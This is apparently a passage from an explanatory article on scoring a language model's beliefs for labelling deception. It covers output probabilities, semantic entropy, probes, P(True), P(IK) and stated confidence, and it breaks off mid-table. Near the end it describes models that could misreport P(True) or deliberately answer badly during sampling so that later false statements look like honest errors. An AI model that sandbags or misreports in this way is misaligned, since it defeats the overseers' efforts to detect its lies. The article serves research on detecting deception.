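Both answers now score 0.9. But these scores are no longer probabilities, and the scores of competing answers can add up to more than 1. Taking the geometric mean can also reverse the order of two answers. Suppose that a model naming a composer assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Bach", which is a single token, and 0.2 to the first of the three tokens in "Shostakovich". The other two tokens are then practically certain. The products are 0.5 and 0.2, but the geometric mean for "Shostakovich" is 0.58, higher than the 0.5 for "Bach", because two of its three tokens only complete a word that the model has already started.

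The prompt before an answer can affect its score even more than the formula does. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers from five open instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions, then scored the same answers after different prompts. After the bare question, the answers had an average length-normalised score of 0.149. After the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and its probability, they averaged 0.732. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as the level of the scores. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the prompt that asked for a guess and its probability.

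Most of the change came from the instruction, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a sentence. A bare name is then an improbable opening, however sure the model is of it. Kim and Kang also compared two answers that the same model had given to the same question under different prompts. The two answers scored almost equally after the bare question, but after the confidence prompt, the answer originally given to that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average. Deception labels have the same problem, because the analyst scores an assertion made under pressure after a neutral prompt. Some of the drop in probability may come from the change of prompt and wording. To limit this, the analyst can score every candidate answer after the same neutral prompt, in the form that the prompt asks for.

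### One meaning, several phrasings

The wording problem is much worse when a model answers in free text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among these phrasings, so each can have a low likelihood even if the model would always answer Paris.

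The model that put 0.6 on Canberra, 0.3 on Sydney and 0.1 on Melbourne might divide its probability like this:

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.30 |
| "Canberra" | 0.25 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.15 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.10 |

The most probable text is now "Sydney", although the model is twice as likely to answer Canberra as Sydney. If it asserted Sydney under pressure, G would be zero when comparing texts, because no other text is more probable, but 0.30 when comparing meanings. Length normalisation doesn't help, because it adjusts for the number of tokens and doesn't add together the probabilities of different phrasings of the same answer.

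The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all texts with the same meaning. Since a model can phrase an answer in more ways than anyone could list, researchers estimate the sum by asking the same question *k* times:

b(m) ≈ (number of answers with meaning m) / k

If six answers out of ten amount to "Canberra", its belief score is 0.6. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.15 for ten samples and 0.07 for fifty. It also depends on the sampling temperature. Canberra had a probability of 0.78 in the one-word version of this example at a temperature of 0.5, so the same model would appear more confident. A meaning that doesn't appear in fifty samples gets a score of zero, though its real probability could be as high as 6%.

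Early versions of this method took the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed grouping answers by meaning in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known with semantic entropy. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then measure how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ b(m) × ln b(m)

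In the example, H is 0.90. Treating the five texts as five different answers would give 1.54, and the difference comes from variation in wording. If all the answers meant the same thing, H would be zero. Later work includes *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha and colleagues, 2026), which is about methods that turn the sampled answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measure uncertainty from the eigenvalues.

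Semantic entropy is measured for a question as a whole, so it has the same value whichever answer the model asserts. High entropy can indicate that the model has no settled view, which helps separate guesses from lies. But low entropy is compatible with both a sincere answer and a blatant lie, and only the belief scores of the individual meanings can distinguish the two.

Treating these shares as beliefs assumes that each answer's share equals the model's confidence that the answer is right, an assumption that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes explicit. The assumption fails if, for example, a model asked for a prime number below ten answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often but is confident that each is correct.

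Matta and colleagues tested whether the shares behave like beliefs by asking two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Answering the whole question should be no easier than answering the second step with the director's name supplied. But in 31% of cases, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model had a higher share for the whole question. With only sixteen samples per question, chance must account for some of these cases. The rest could mean either that the model's beliefs are inconsistent or that the shares do not measure them. Rewording a question also changed the share by 0.16 on average. Still, the shares separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.825, even if they do not obey the rules of probability.

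### How training on tokens could calibrate meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model's probabilities are often calibrated when the probabilities of different phrasings of the same answer are added together. There is no obvious reason to expect this, because the model learns to predict tokens and nothing in its training groups "Paris" with "It's Paris". They also proposed an explanation.

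They start with a collapsing function, which takes a question and a text and returns a class. If the classes are meanings, the function sends all three sentences about Paris to the same class. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its texts, as in the Canberra example. The model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely class, and its answer counts as correct if this class contains the right answer. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

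The argument then turns on the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose that a model's favoured meaning has a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right for only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every phrasing of that meaning by 0.64, and then rescaling so that everything adds to 1, brings its confidence down to 0.6. The part of the average loss that depends on the choice between the favoured meaning and all the others falls:

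before: −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

after: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673

The rest of the loss, which comes from the choice of words within each group, stays the same because the relative probabilities there have not changed. A simple adjustment would therefore lower the miscalibrated model's loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated on its favoured classes if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

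This holds for any collapsing function, including one that sorts answers by their first letter, so the proof alone does not show that a real model will be calibrated on meanings. The next step is to assume that base models have made all the easily learned improvements by the end of training. This seems plausible, and related theorems about simpler networks give it some support.

The remaining question is whether this adjustment is easy to learn. To make the answer "Paris" less likely, however it is worded, a model has to change the probability of its first token. This requires an estimate, before it has written anything, of how likely it is to answer "Paris", but not of whether that answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has such an estimate at every point in its answer, a small addition to the network could make the adjustment. They do not prove that training would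 find this addition, so the explanation as a whole is a conjecture, though its predictions can be tested. Base models should be calibrated on meanings when they can predict their own answers in advance. Calibration may fail when a model has to reason its way to an answer, or when its later training used a different kind of loss.

### Results for base models, assistants and reasoning

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four datasets with open-ended answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (hard factual questions). Every prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics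 only, after reasoning step by step.

The models answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. Simple text-matching rules extracted the final answer from both short and step-by-step solutions to math problems. For all other responses, another language model extracted the core answer, and for factual questions it also judged which answers meant the same thing. Miscalibration was measured with a version of ECE that smooths over the boundaries between groups.

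| Model | Short answer or sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model gets more questions wrong, but it gives its answers correspondingly lower probabilities. Calibration changed little when the models answered in full sentences, although this gave them many more ways to word the same answer. This is good evidence that a base model's probabilities carry graded information about facts, not just phrasing.

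To find which part of later training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version trained with DPO after instruction tuning. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two did better. The theory predicts this pattern, because instruction tuning by imitation uses the same kind of loss as the original training and DPO does not. But one family of models is weak evidence. In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Nakkiran and colleagues write that "instruction-tuning procedures" in general break calibration, which goes further than this comparison supports.

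Base models that reason step by step are underconfident because the method defines an answer's confidence as the share of attempts that reach it. If 30 of 50 attempts at a school math problem reach the right number and the other 20 go wrong in different ways, the most common answer has a confidence of 0.6. But on GSM8K the most common answer is almost always right, so accuracy across many such problems is far above 60%.

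To test the proposed cause, Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to base models so that each, given only a GSM8K question, would immediately produce the same spread of answers as its model. Where the add-ons did this badly, the original models tended to be poorly calibrated. The experiment covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and nearly all the bad cases involved step-by-step answers, so the result mainly confirms the contrast between reasoning and direct answers.

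These results do not automatically carry over to deception labels. An assistant that was trained on preferences and reasons before answering meets neither condition for calibration. The theory also requires questions that resemble the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

The form of calibration they tested also covers only the favoured meaning, whereas a lie usually asserts a different one. This matters little when the favourite has a high probability. At 0.95, for example, all other answers share 0.05, so G must be at least 0.90. But if the favourite has only 0.5, the asserted answer could have any probability from 0 to 0.5, and calibration on favourites does not show which. The probabilities are therefore most reliable for the clearest lies and least reliable for the leaning cases, which are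 the main reason to want a graded label.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

All the scores so far treat what a model is likely to write as a guide to what it knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested how much this leaves out. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to score correct answers above plausible wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

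K runs from 0 to 1, and a model has full knowledge of a fact if K is 1. The definition works with any scoring method, so it can be used to compare output probabilities with scores taken from inside the model. K resembles AUROC, except that it compares answers to the same question and gives no credit for ties.

One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The last column gives the scores from a probe of the model's internal activations.

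| Answer | Output probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

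Length normalisation makes the ranking worse, because it lifts "BMW Group" above "Volvo" although the model is much less likely to write "BMW Group". The probe ranks both correct answers first, so by this definition the model has full knowledge of the fact, but it gives "Volvo" only 0.080. Using that number directly as a belief score would suggest that the model takes a correct answer to be false. K measures whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, not the probability that the deception grades require.

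The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and drew 1,000 answers to each question, adding the reference answer if the model had not produced it. A language model marked every answer as right or wrong. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones that the model could already answer.

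The probe gave a higher K than any output-based score in all twelve combinations of model and topic. Its average advantage over the best of these scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best output-based score was always P(True). It beat the plain likelihood of an answer every time, which shows that models can recognise some answers that they are unlikely to write.

In extreme cases, which made up 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct and the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The probe had learned from correct answers that the models produced readily, so any shortcut it picked up would probably favour likely answers over rare ones, which makes the finding more convincing. Missing correct answers also limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Choosing the sampled answer that the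 probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%, compared with 32.0% when the reference answer was always among the candidates.

A low output probability for the truth is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Earlier work also gives reason not to treat every disagreement between a probe and an output as a sign of lying. Liu and colleagues compared the two in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both much older models, on three question datasets. Most disagreements arose when either the probe or the output was uncertain. Cases where the output was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were rare on two of the datasets. The third had a significant number of them, but the probe also made many errors there.

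Part of a probe's advantage may also come from its training, since it learns from many labelled examples and the model usually answers without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its outputs became more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets. Gekhman and colleagues address a related worry, that a probe may detect the model's uncertainty rather than its knowledge of the fact. They argue that detecting uncertainty helps less with correctly ranking all the candidate answers to one question than with classifying single statements as true or false. This is a fair answer, but their probe still had training that the output scores did not.

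The models in these experiments were under no pressure to mislead. The model that answered "BMW" would have given the same answer to a neutral question, so its answer is best classed as an error, even if the probe correctly detects better information in its activations. A probe-based belief score would label the answer a knowing falsehood, so an analyst who uses such a score should also check whether the model can give the right answer when nothing discourages it.

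## Asking the model whether an answer is true

As the Volvo example showed, asking a model whether an answer is true can reveal that it recognises a correct answer it would almost never write. Asking also avoids much of the wording problem, because the reply is a single token however long the answer is. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues developed this method at the AI company Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and called the score P(True). They also trained models to estimate, before there is any answer to judge, the probability that a model will answer a question correctly. They called this P(IK), short for "I know".

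### From a claim to a probability

Getting P(True) takes four steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a "proposed answer" and asks whether it is true or false.
3. The researcher reads the probabilities of the two options as the model's next token.
4. The researcher divides the probability of "True" by the total for both options.

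P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.54 and "False" 0.06, P(True) is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. The proposed answer does not have to come from the model. To label deception, the analyst can take the claim the model made under pressure, ask whether it is true in a fresh conversation with a neutral prompt, and use P(True) as the belief score *b*.

P(True) can handle questions with several right answers because the model evaluates each answer separately. In the prime-number example, it can rate 2, 3, 5 and 7 all as almost certainly correct, no matter how often it samples each one.

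A model asked whether its answers are true can accept several that exclude each other. Matta and colleagues asked their 30-billion-parameter reasoning model 1,500 hard factual questions, sixteen times each, and added up its P(True) scores for the different answers to each question. The total should have been 1, but it was off by 4.1 on average, as if the model had accepted about five incompatible answers to a typical question. When a model accepts nearly every answer, a high P(True) for its assertion is weak evidence that the assertion is sincere. Comparing that score with its scores for rival answers is more informative.

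### Base models judging their own answers

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with four base models of 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice tests, including exam questions, logic problems and TruthfulQA. The models were well calibrated on lettered options, and their calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The largest model was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA.

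This result depended on the format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely even after seeing examples. The new option requires a model to judge whether each of the other answers is right, rather than just compare them. Asking whether a single option was true or false worked better. The largest model was well calibrated on a mix of right and wrong options, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes.

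Models had more trouble judging their own answers, since their mistakes tend to be ones they rate as plausible. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and filling in the last word of a passage. Without worked examples from the task, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated, and almost all its arithmetic answers scored above 0.5. Twenty worked examples made the scores reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC less.

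Kadavath and colleagues improved the model's self-assessment further by showing it five of its own samples before asking about one of them. For a question about the third US president, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model is then asked whether "James Monroe" is correct. This helped considerably on tasks with short answers and less on mathematics and programming. An analyst labelling deception would need to draw the samples from a neutral prompt, because samples from a prompt that pressures the model could repeat the false claim and make it look well supported.

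Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. The models' ability to judge answers was therefore improving faster than their ability to produce them. If that continues in larger models, they will more often recognise a false claim without being able to give the correct answer.

### P(True) on newer models

Later results have been much less consistent. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked instruction-tuned models whether their own answers to MMLU, a large set of exam questions, were correct. They also trained Qwen3-8B to judge the answers, using records of which questions eight models had got right and wrong.

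| Model that gave the answers | AUROC of its own P(True) | ECE of its own P(True) | AUROC of the trained judge | ECE of the trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.200 | 0.849 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.042 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.074 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

Qwen3-32B judged its own answers well, but Llama3-70B did little better than chance. Phi-3-mini had the lowest calibration error of the three and still ranked its answers poorly.

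P(True) has done worse in other tests. On the hard factual questions, Matta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.596 for P(True), far below the 0.825 for sample shares. Most P(True) scores were close to 0 or 1 whether or not the answer was right. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports P(True) AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables. One of them, a Gemini model, scored 0.507 with P(True) but 0.812 when it stated its confidence. The paper concludes that asking the second question destroys the original signal. A more cautious reading is that the model had useful information about its answers that P(True) failed to capture.

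Several differences could explain the decline. The 2022 results came from base models that had seen worked examples, while the later ones mostly come from assistants or reasoning models that researchers asked directly. Preference training can also raise a model's confidence in its own answers. Rescaling may correct the calibration but cannot improve a ranking that is close to chance. P(True) therefore needs checking on each model and type of question before anyone uses it as a belief score.

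An outside judge cannot supply the belief score, even if it is more accurate than the model it judges. The trained judge in the table, an 8-billion-parameter model, assessed Llama3-70B's answers far better than Llama3-70B did, but it predicts whether an answer is correct and can use its own knowledge to do so. When Xiao and colleagues trained both Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B as judges, Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did, which they attribute to Qwen knowing more of the answers. If Qwen rejects a claim that Llama made, Llama may still have believed it.

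### Estimating success before there is an answer

To train a model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and marked them right or wrong. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They gave the model an extra output, called a value head, which computes one probability from the model's internal state at the last token of the question. They trained the head and the rest of the model together to predict the labels.

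The repeated labels teach the model a proportion. If *k* of the 30 answers were right and the predicted probability is *p*, the average loss for the question is

−(k/30) × ln p − (1 − k/30) × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when *p* equals k/30. If 20 of the 30 answers are right, the loss is 0.64 when *p* is 0.67 and 0.84 when *p* is 0.9, so training penalises overconfidence even on a question the model usually gets right.

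The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model predicted its own success, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on every task listed except school mathematics. For AUROC, a question counts as known if more than half the sampled answers were right.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
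| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Predictions were well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on new tasks. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them improved greatly once it had also trained on arithmetic. On the missing-word task, it gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. On school mathematics, broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

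P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although training had used only bare questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Good hints for mathematics problems raised P(IK) more than misleading hints did, but the misleading hints still raised it somewhat. An analyst should therefore estimate P(IK) with the same documents and tool results that the model had when it made the disputed claim.

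Later versions need much less training. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) left the models unchanged and trained a linear probe on their activations after they had read a question. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also predicted whether the models would answer correctly on other factual datasets, and did so better than the confidence the models stated before answering. When a model replied "I don't know", its probe score tended to be low. For vision-language models, *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses a similar classifier, also called P(IK), as a baseline and improves on it by adding a training signal from blanked-out images.

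Marking answers as right or wrong is the laborious part of the original method. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reduced this work by training in two stages. A small addition to the model first learns to predict how many of 20 sampled answers will agree with the model's most likely answer, which requires no knowledge of the truth. It then learns from a limited number of questions with marked answers. With 1,000 of these, it performed about 98% as well as it did with all 560,000 marked. The three models used had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

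If a model repeats the same misconception in all 20 samples, the first training target is 1 and the second is 0. A low P(IK) can mean that the model has no settled answer or that it has settled on a wrong one, and agreement between samples helps distinguish the two. P(IK) can also be high when the model has no specific knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, which a random guess would get right about 75% of the time.

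### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A P(IK) classifier might learn only which questions are hard. It would then give similar scores to a model that knows an obscure fact and one that doesn't, but a deception label has to distinguish between the two.

To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on one pass plus a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained both to predict P(IK) on trivia and looked at the questions that only one model had answered correctly.

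| Group of questions | Mean score from model A | Mean score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer itself. If the scores reflected only how hard the questions were for both models, both should have given higher scores to the same group. But the differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points, and self-knowledge isn't the only possible explanation. A classifier trained on A's results could have learned that A is good at sports questions without detecting whether A knows a particular result.

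A second experiment addressed this possibility by training each model to predict the other's record as well as its own. On B's record, B scored an AUROC of 0.872 and A scored 0.846. On A's record, both scored 0.863. The evidence for self-knowledge was therefore weak and came only from B.

Newer studies have repeated the comparison with larger and more varied models. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. The similar scores are therefore not strong evidence against self-knowledge, because accuracy leaves so little room here for either model to show an advantage.

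Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used AUROC instead. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's on the same question. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one would succeed usually also applied to the other.

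They then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On two trivia-style datasets, all four models' own activations now predicted their correctness better than the other model's activations did, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, as it might if the signal came from retrieving a fact. There was no such advantage on competition mathematics, where difficulty seems to depend more on the problem than on what a particular model remembers. The test somewhat favours a model's own activations, because on these questions any sign that the other model will succeed is misleading. Even so, the result is some evidence that the probes detect a little self-knowledge about facts, in addition to a larger signal of question difficulty.

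A model's hidden states can also help predict, partway through its reasoning, whether its answer will be correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines a model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe on its hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the estimate is imprecise. The hidden states also did not outperform every method of reading the visible text, so it is unclear how much of the signal was available only from the hidden states.

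An analyst who has the correct answer can avoid most of this uncertainty by measuring the model's success rate directly. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) samples 20 answers to each question and uses the share that are right as P(IK). It separately measures the model's verdict on a particular answer. The sampled share has a margin of error, but it comes from the model being studied and does not require a classifier to estimate what that model knows.

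### Using both scores in a deception label

P(True) is about the claim the model made, so it can serve as the belief score *b*. P(IK) is about the question and stays the same whatever the model claims. It is useful for showing whether the model could have given the right answer, and so whether a failure to give it might be due to inability.

The rodeo question shows how P(IK) and P(True) can diverge. With a P(IK) of 0.18, the model probably can't name Idaho. Suppose it says "Utah" under pressure and has a P(True) of 0.45 for that answer. This looks like a guess. If it says "Rhode Island" instead, with a P(True) of 0.02, it has asserted something it rates as almost certainly false, even though it doesn't know which state is correct. A label based on P(IK) alone would classify both answers as ignorance.

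The table extends the example to other combinations. In each case the asserted claim is false, and the numbers are illustrative.

| P(IK) | P(True) for the claim | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | Knowing falsehood by a model that could have given the right answer |
| 0.18 | 0.02 | Knowing falsehood by a model that could not have given the right answer |
| 0.18 | 0.45 | Guess |
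| 0.05 | 0.95 | Sincere error |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Conflict between the scores |

P(IK) hardly affects whether the first two cases count as lies, but it shows what an honest reply would have been. The first model should have given the correct answer, and the second should have said that it didn't know. Training the second model to state the facts would not help unless it also learned to say when it doesn't know them.

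In the last row, the model usually answers correctly but also accepts the false claim when someone proposes it. It may tend to agree with any plausible suggestion, as the models that accepted several incompatible answers seem to have done. Asking it about the correct answer and a few other wrong ones would show whether it can tell them apart. If it rates them all at about 0.90, its P(True) for the asserted claim is weak evidence of what it believed.

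Both scores also depend on the model's cooperation during measurement. Kadavath and colleagues say that their work does not address models that learn to deceive, and that intentional deception would counteract the simple trends they found. P(True) is itself an output, so a model could misreport its judgement. A P(IK) classifier uses internal activations, but it is trained on the model's own answers. A model that deliberately answered badly during sampling would therefore lower its measured P(IK), and its later false statements would look like honest mistakes.

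## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

P(True) comes from token probabilities, and most P(IK) estimates come from internal activations. Many companies expose neither for their commercial models. However, a researcher can ask any model that answers questions to state its confidence, and get a reply such as "80%" or "highly likely". A prompt or further training can change this reply as easily as any other text. Before using it as a belief score, a researcher needs to know whether it reflects anything inside the model and how much it depends on the way the researcher asks.

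### Four ways to ask

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared four basic methods:

- A number with the answer. The prompt requests "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0.
- A number in a second turn. The model gives only its answer, and a follow-up message then asks for the probability that it is correct.
- Several candidate answers. The model lists two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counts as its answer.
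- A phrase. The model picks an expression from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and the researcher converts it into a number.

Tian and colleagues converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways. One used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested to them. The other used how often the model was right when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions, so "likely" became 0.55 if 55% of its "likely" answers were right. The second conversion gives better calibration but is less suitable for a deception label. If a model is sincerely sure of answers that are often wrong, its "almost certain" might become 0.6, which would give a disbelief of 0.4 for claims it fully accepts.

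Listing several candidates suits a graded label best because it can provide both probabilities in G, while a single rated answer provides only one. If the list omits the asserted claim, the analyst has to present that claim separately and ask for a rating. The prompt also doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1.

When a model states its confidence matters too, because any pressure that influenced its answer can also influence a number given in the same reply. Asad and colleagues checked for this by using a fresh conversation.

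### Results on the models of 2023

Tian and colleagues tested five assistants: gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. They used a language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. Many of the assistants did not provide token probabilities, so they mainly compared stated confidence with answer frequencies. They had each assistant answer every question ten times and took the share of the most common answer as its confidence.

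The table gives the ECE for gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency among ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess with a number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, number in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses with numbers | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, converted by survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
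| Phrase, converted by past accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

When the model gave a number with its answer, that number had a lower ECE than the frequencies on all three datasets. Asking for the number in a second turn removed most of this advantage and made it worse than the frequencies on SciQ. Calibration on SciQ and TruthfulQA was much better when the model rated four guesses instead of one. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternative answers. Reasoning step by step before answering did not improve calibration.

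The gain on TriviaQA looks smaller on other measures. Tian and colleagues also rescaled each method's confidences with a single fitted parameter and then calculated Brier scores. The frequencies scored 0.142 and the four guesses 0.144, so neither had a real advantage after rescaling. On TruthfulQA, the four guesses still did better, scoring 0.284 against 0.345.

Calibration error on TruthfulQA stayed large for every assistant. Even with four guesses, ECE was 0.198 for GPT-4, 0.274 for Claude 2 and 0.372 for Claude 1. The two GPT models chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other datasets but were still poorly calibrated. This miscalibration matters less if stated confidence is used to measure what a model believes rather than how accurate it is, because a model that has learned a misconception should state high confidence in it.

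The results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. On TriviaQA, a number given with the answer reduced ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but the Brier score after rescaling rose from 0.156 to 0.186. A third measure, which Tian and colleagues call AUC, also got worse, falling from 0.865 to 0.793. It tracks the accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are dropped, so unlike AUROC, it depends partly on how many answers are right overall. Llama's stated confidence was therefore closer to its accuracy on average but less useful for picking out its mistakes. Claude 1 showed the same pattern on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, Llama's four guesses improved on the frequencies by all three measures.

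These results show that some assistants could give useful statements of confidence without being trained to. They are weak evidence about current models, because token probabilities did better than stated confidence in some comparisons from 2026.

### Where the number comes from

A model might produce its number by converting its token probabilities into a percentage, by assessing the answer in some other way, or by repeating a figure that often follows such answers in text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind investigated this, mainly with the company's open model Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and the short answer it had given earlier, then asked it to rate its confidence without reasoning first, using one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its ratings were moderately informative, with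 an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

The method relies on the fact that a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Gemma has 62 layers, and each token has a set of activations at every layer. In the prompt, a newline separates the answer from the request for a rating. If the newline's activations already contain an assessment of the answer, the model made that assessment before it reached the request. Otherwise, the model may work out its confidence only at the colon that ends the prompt, just before it writes the rating.

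Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations in five ways and used the token after the newline as a control.

| Intervention | Effect on the stated confidence |
|---|---|
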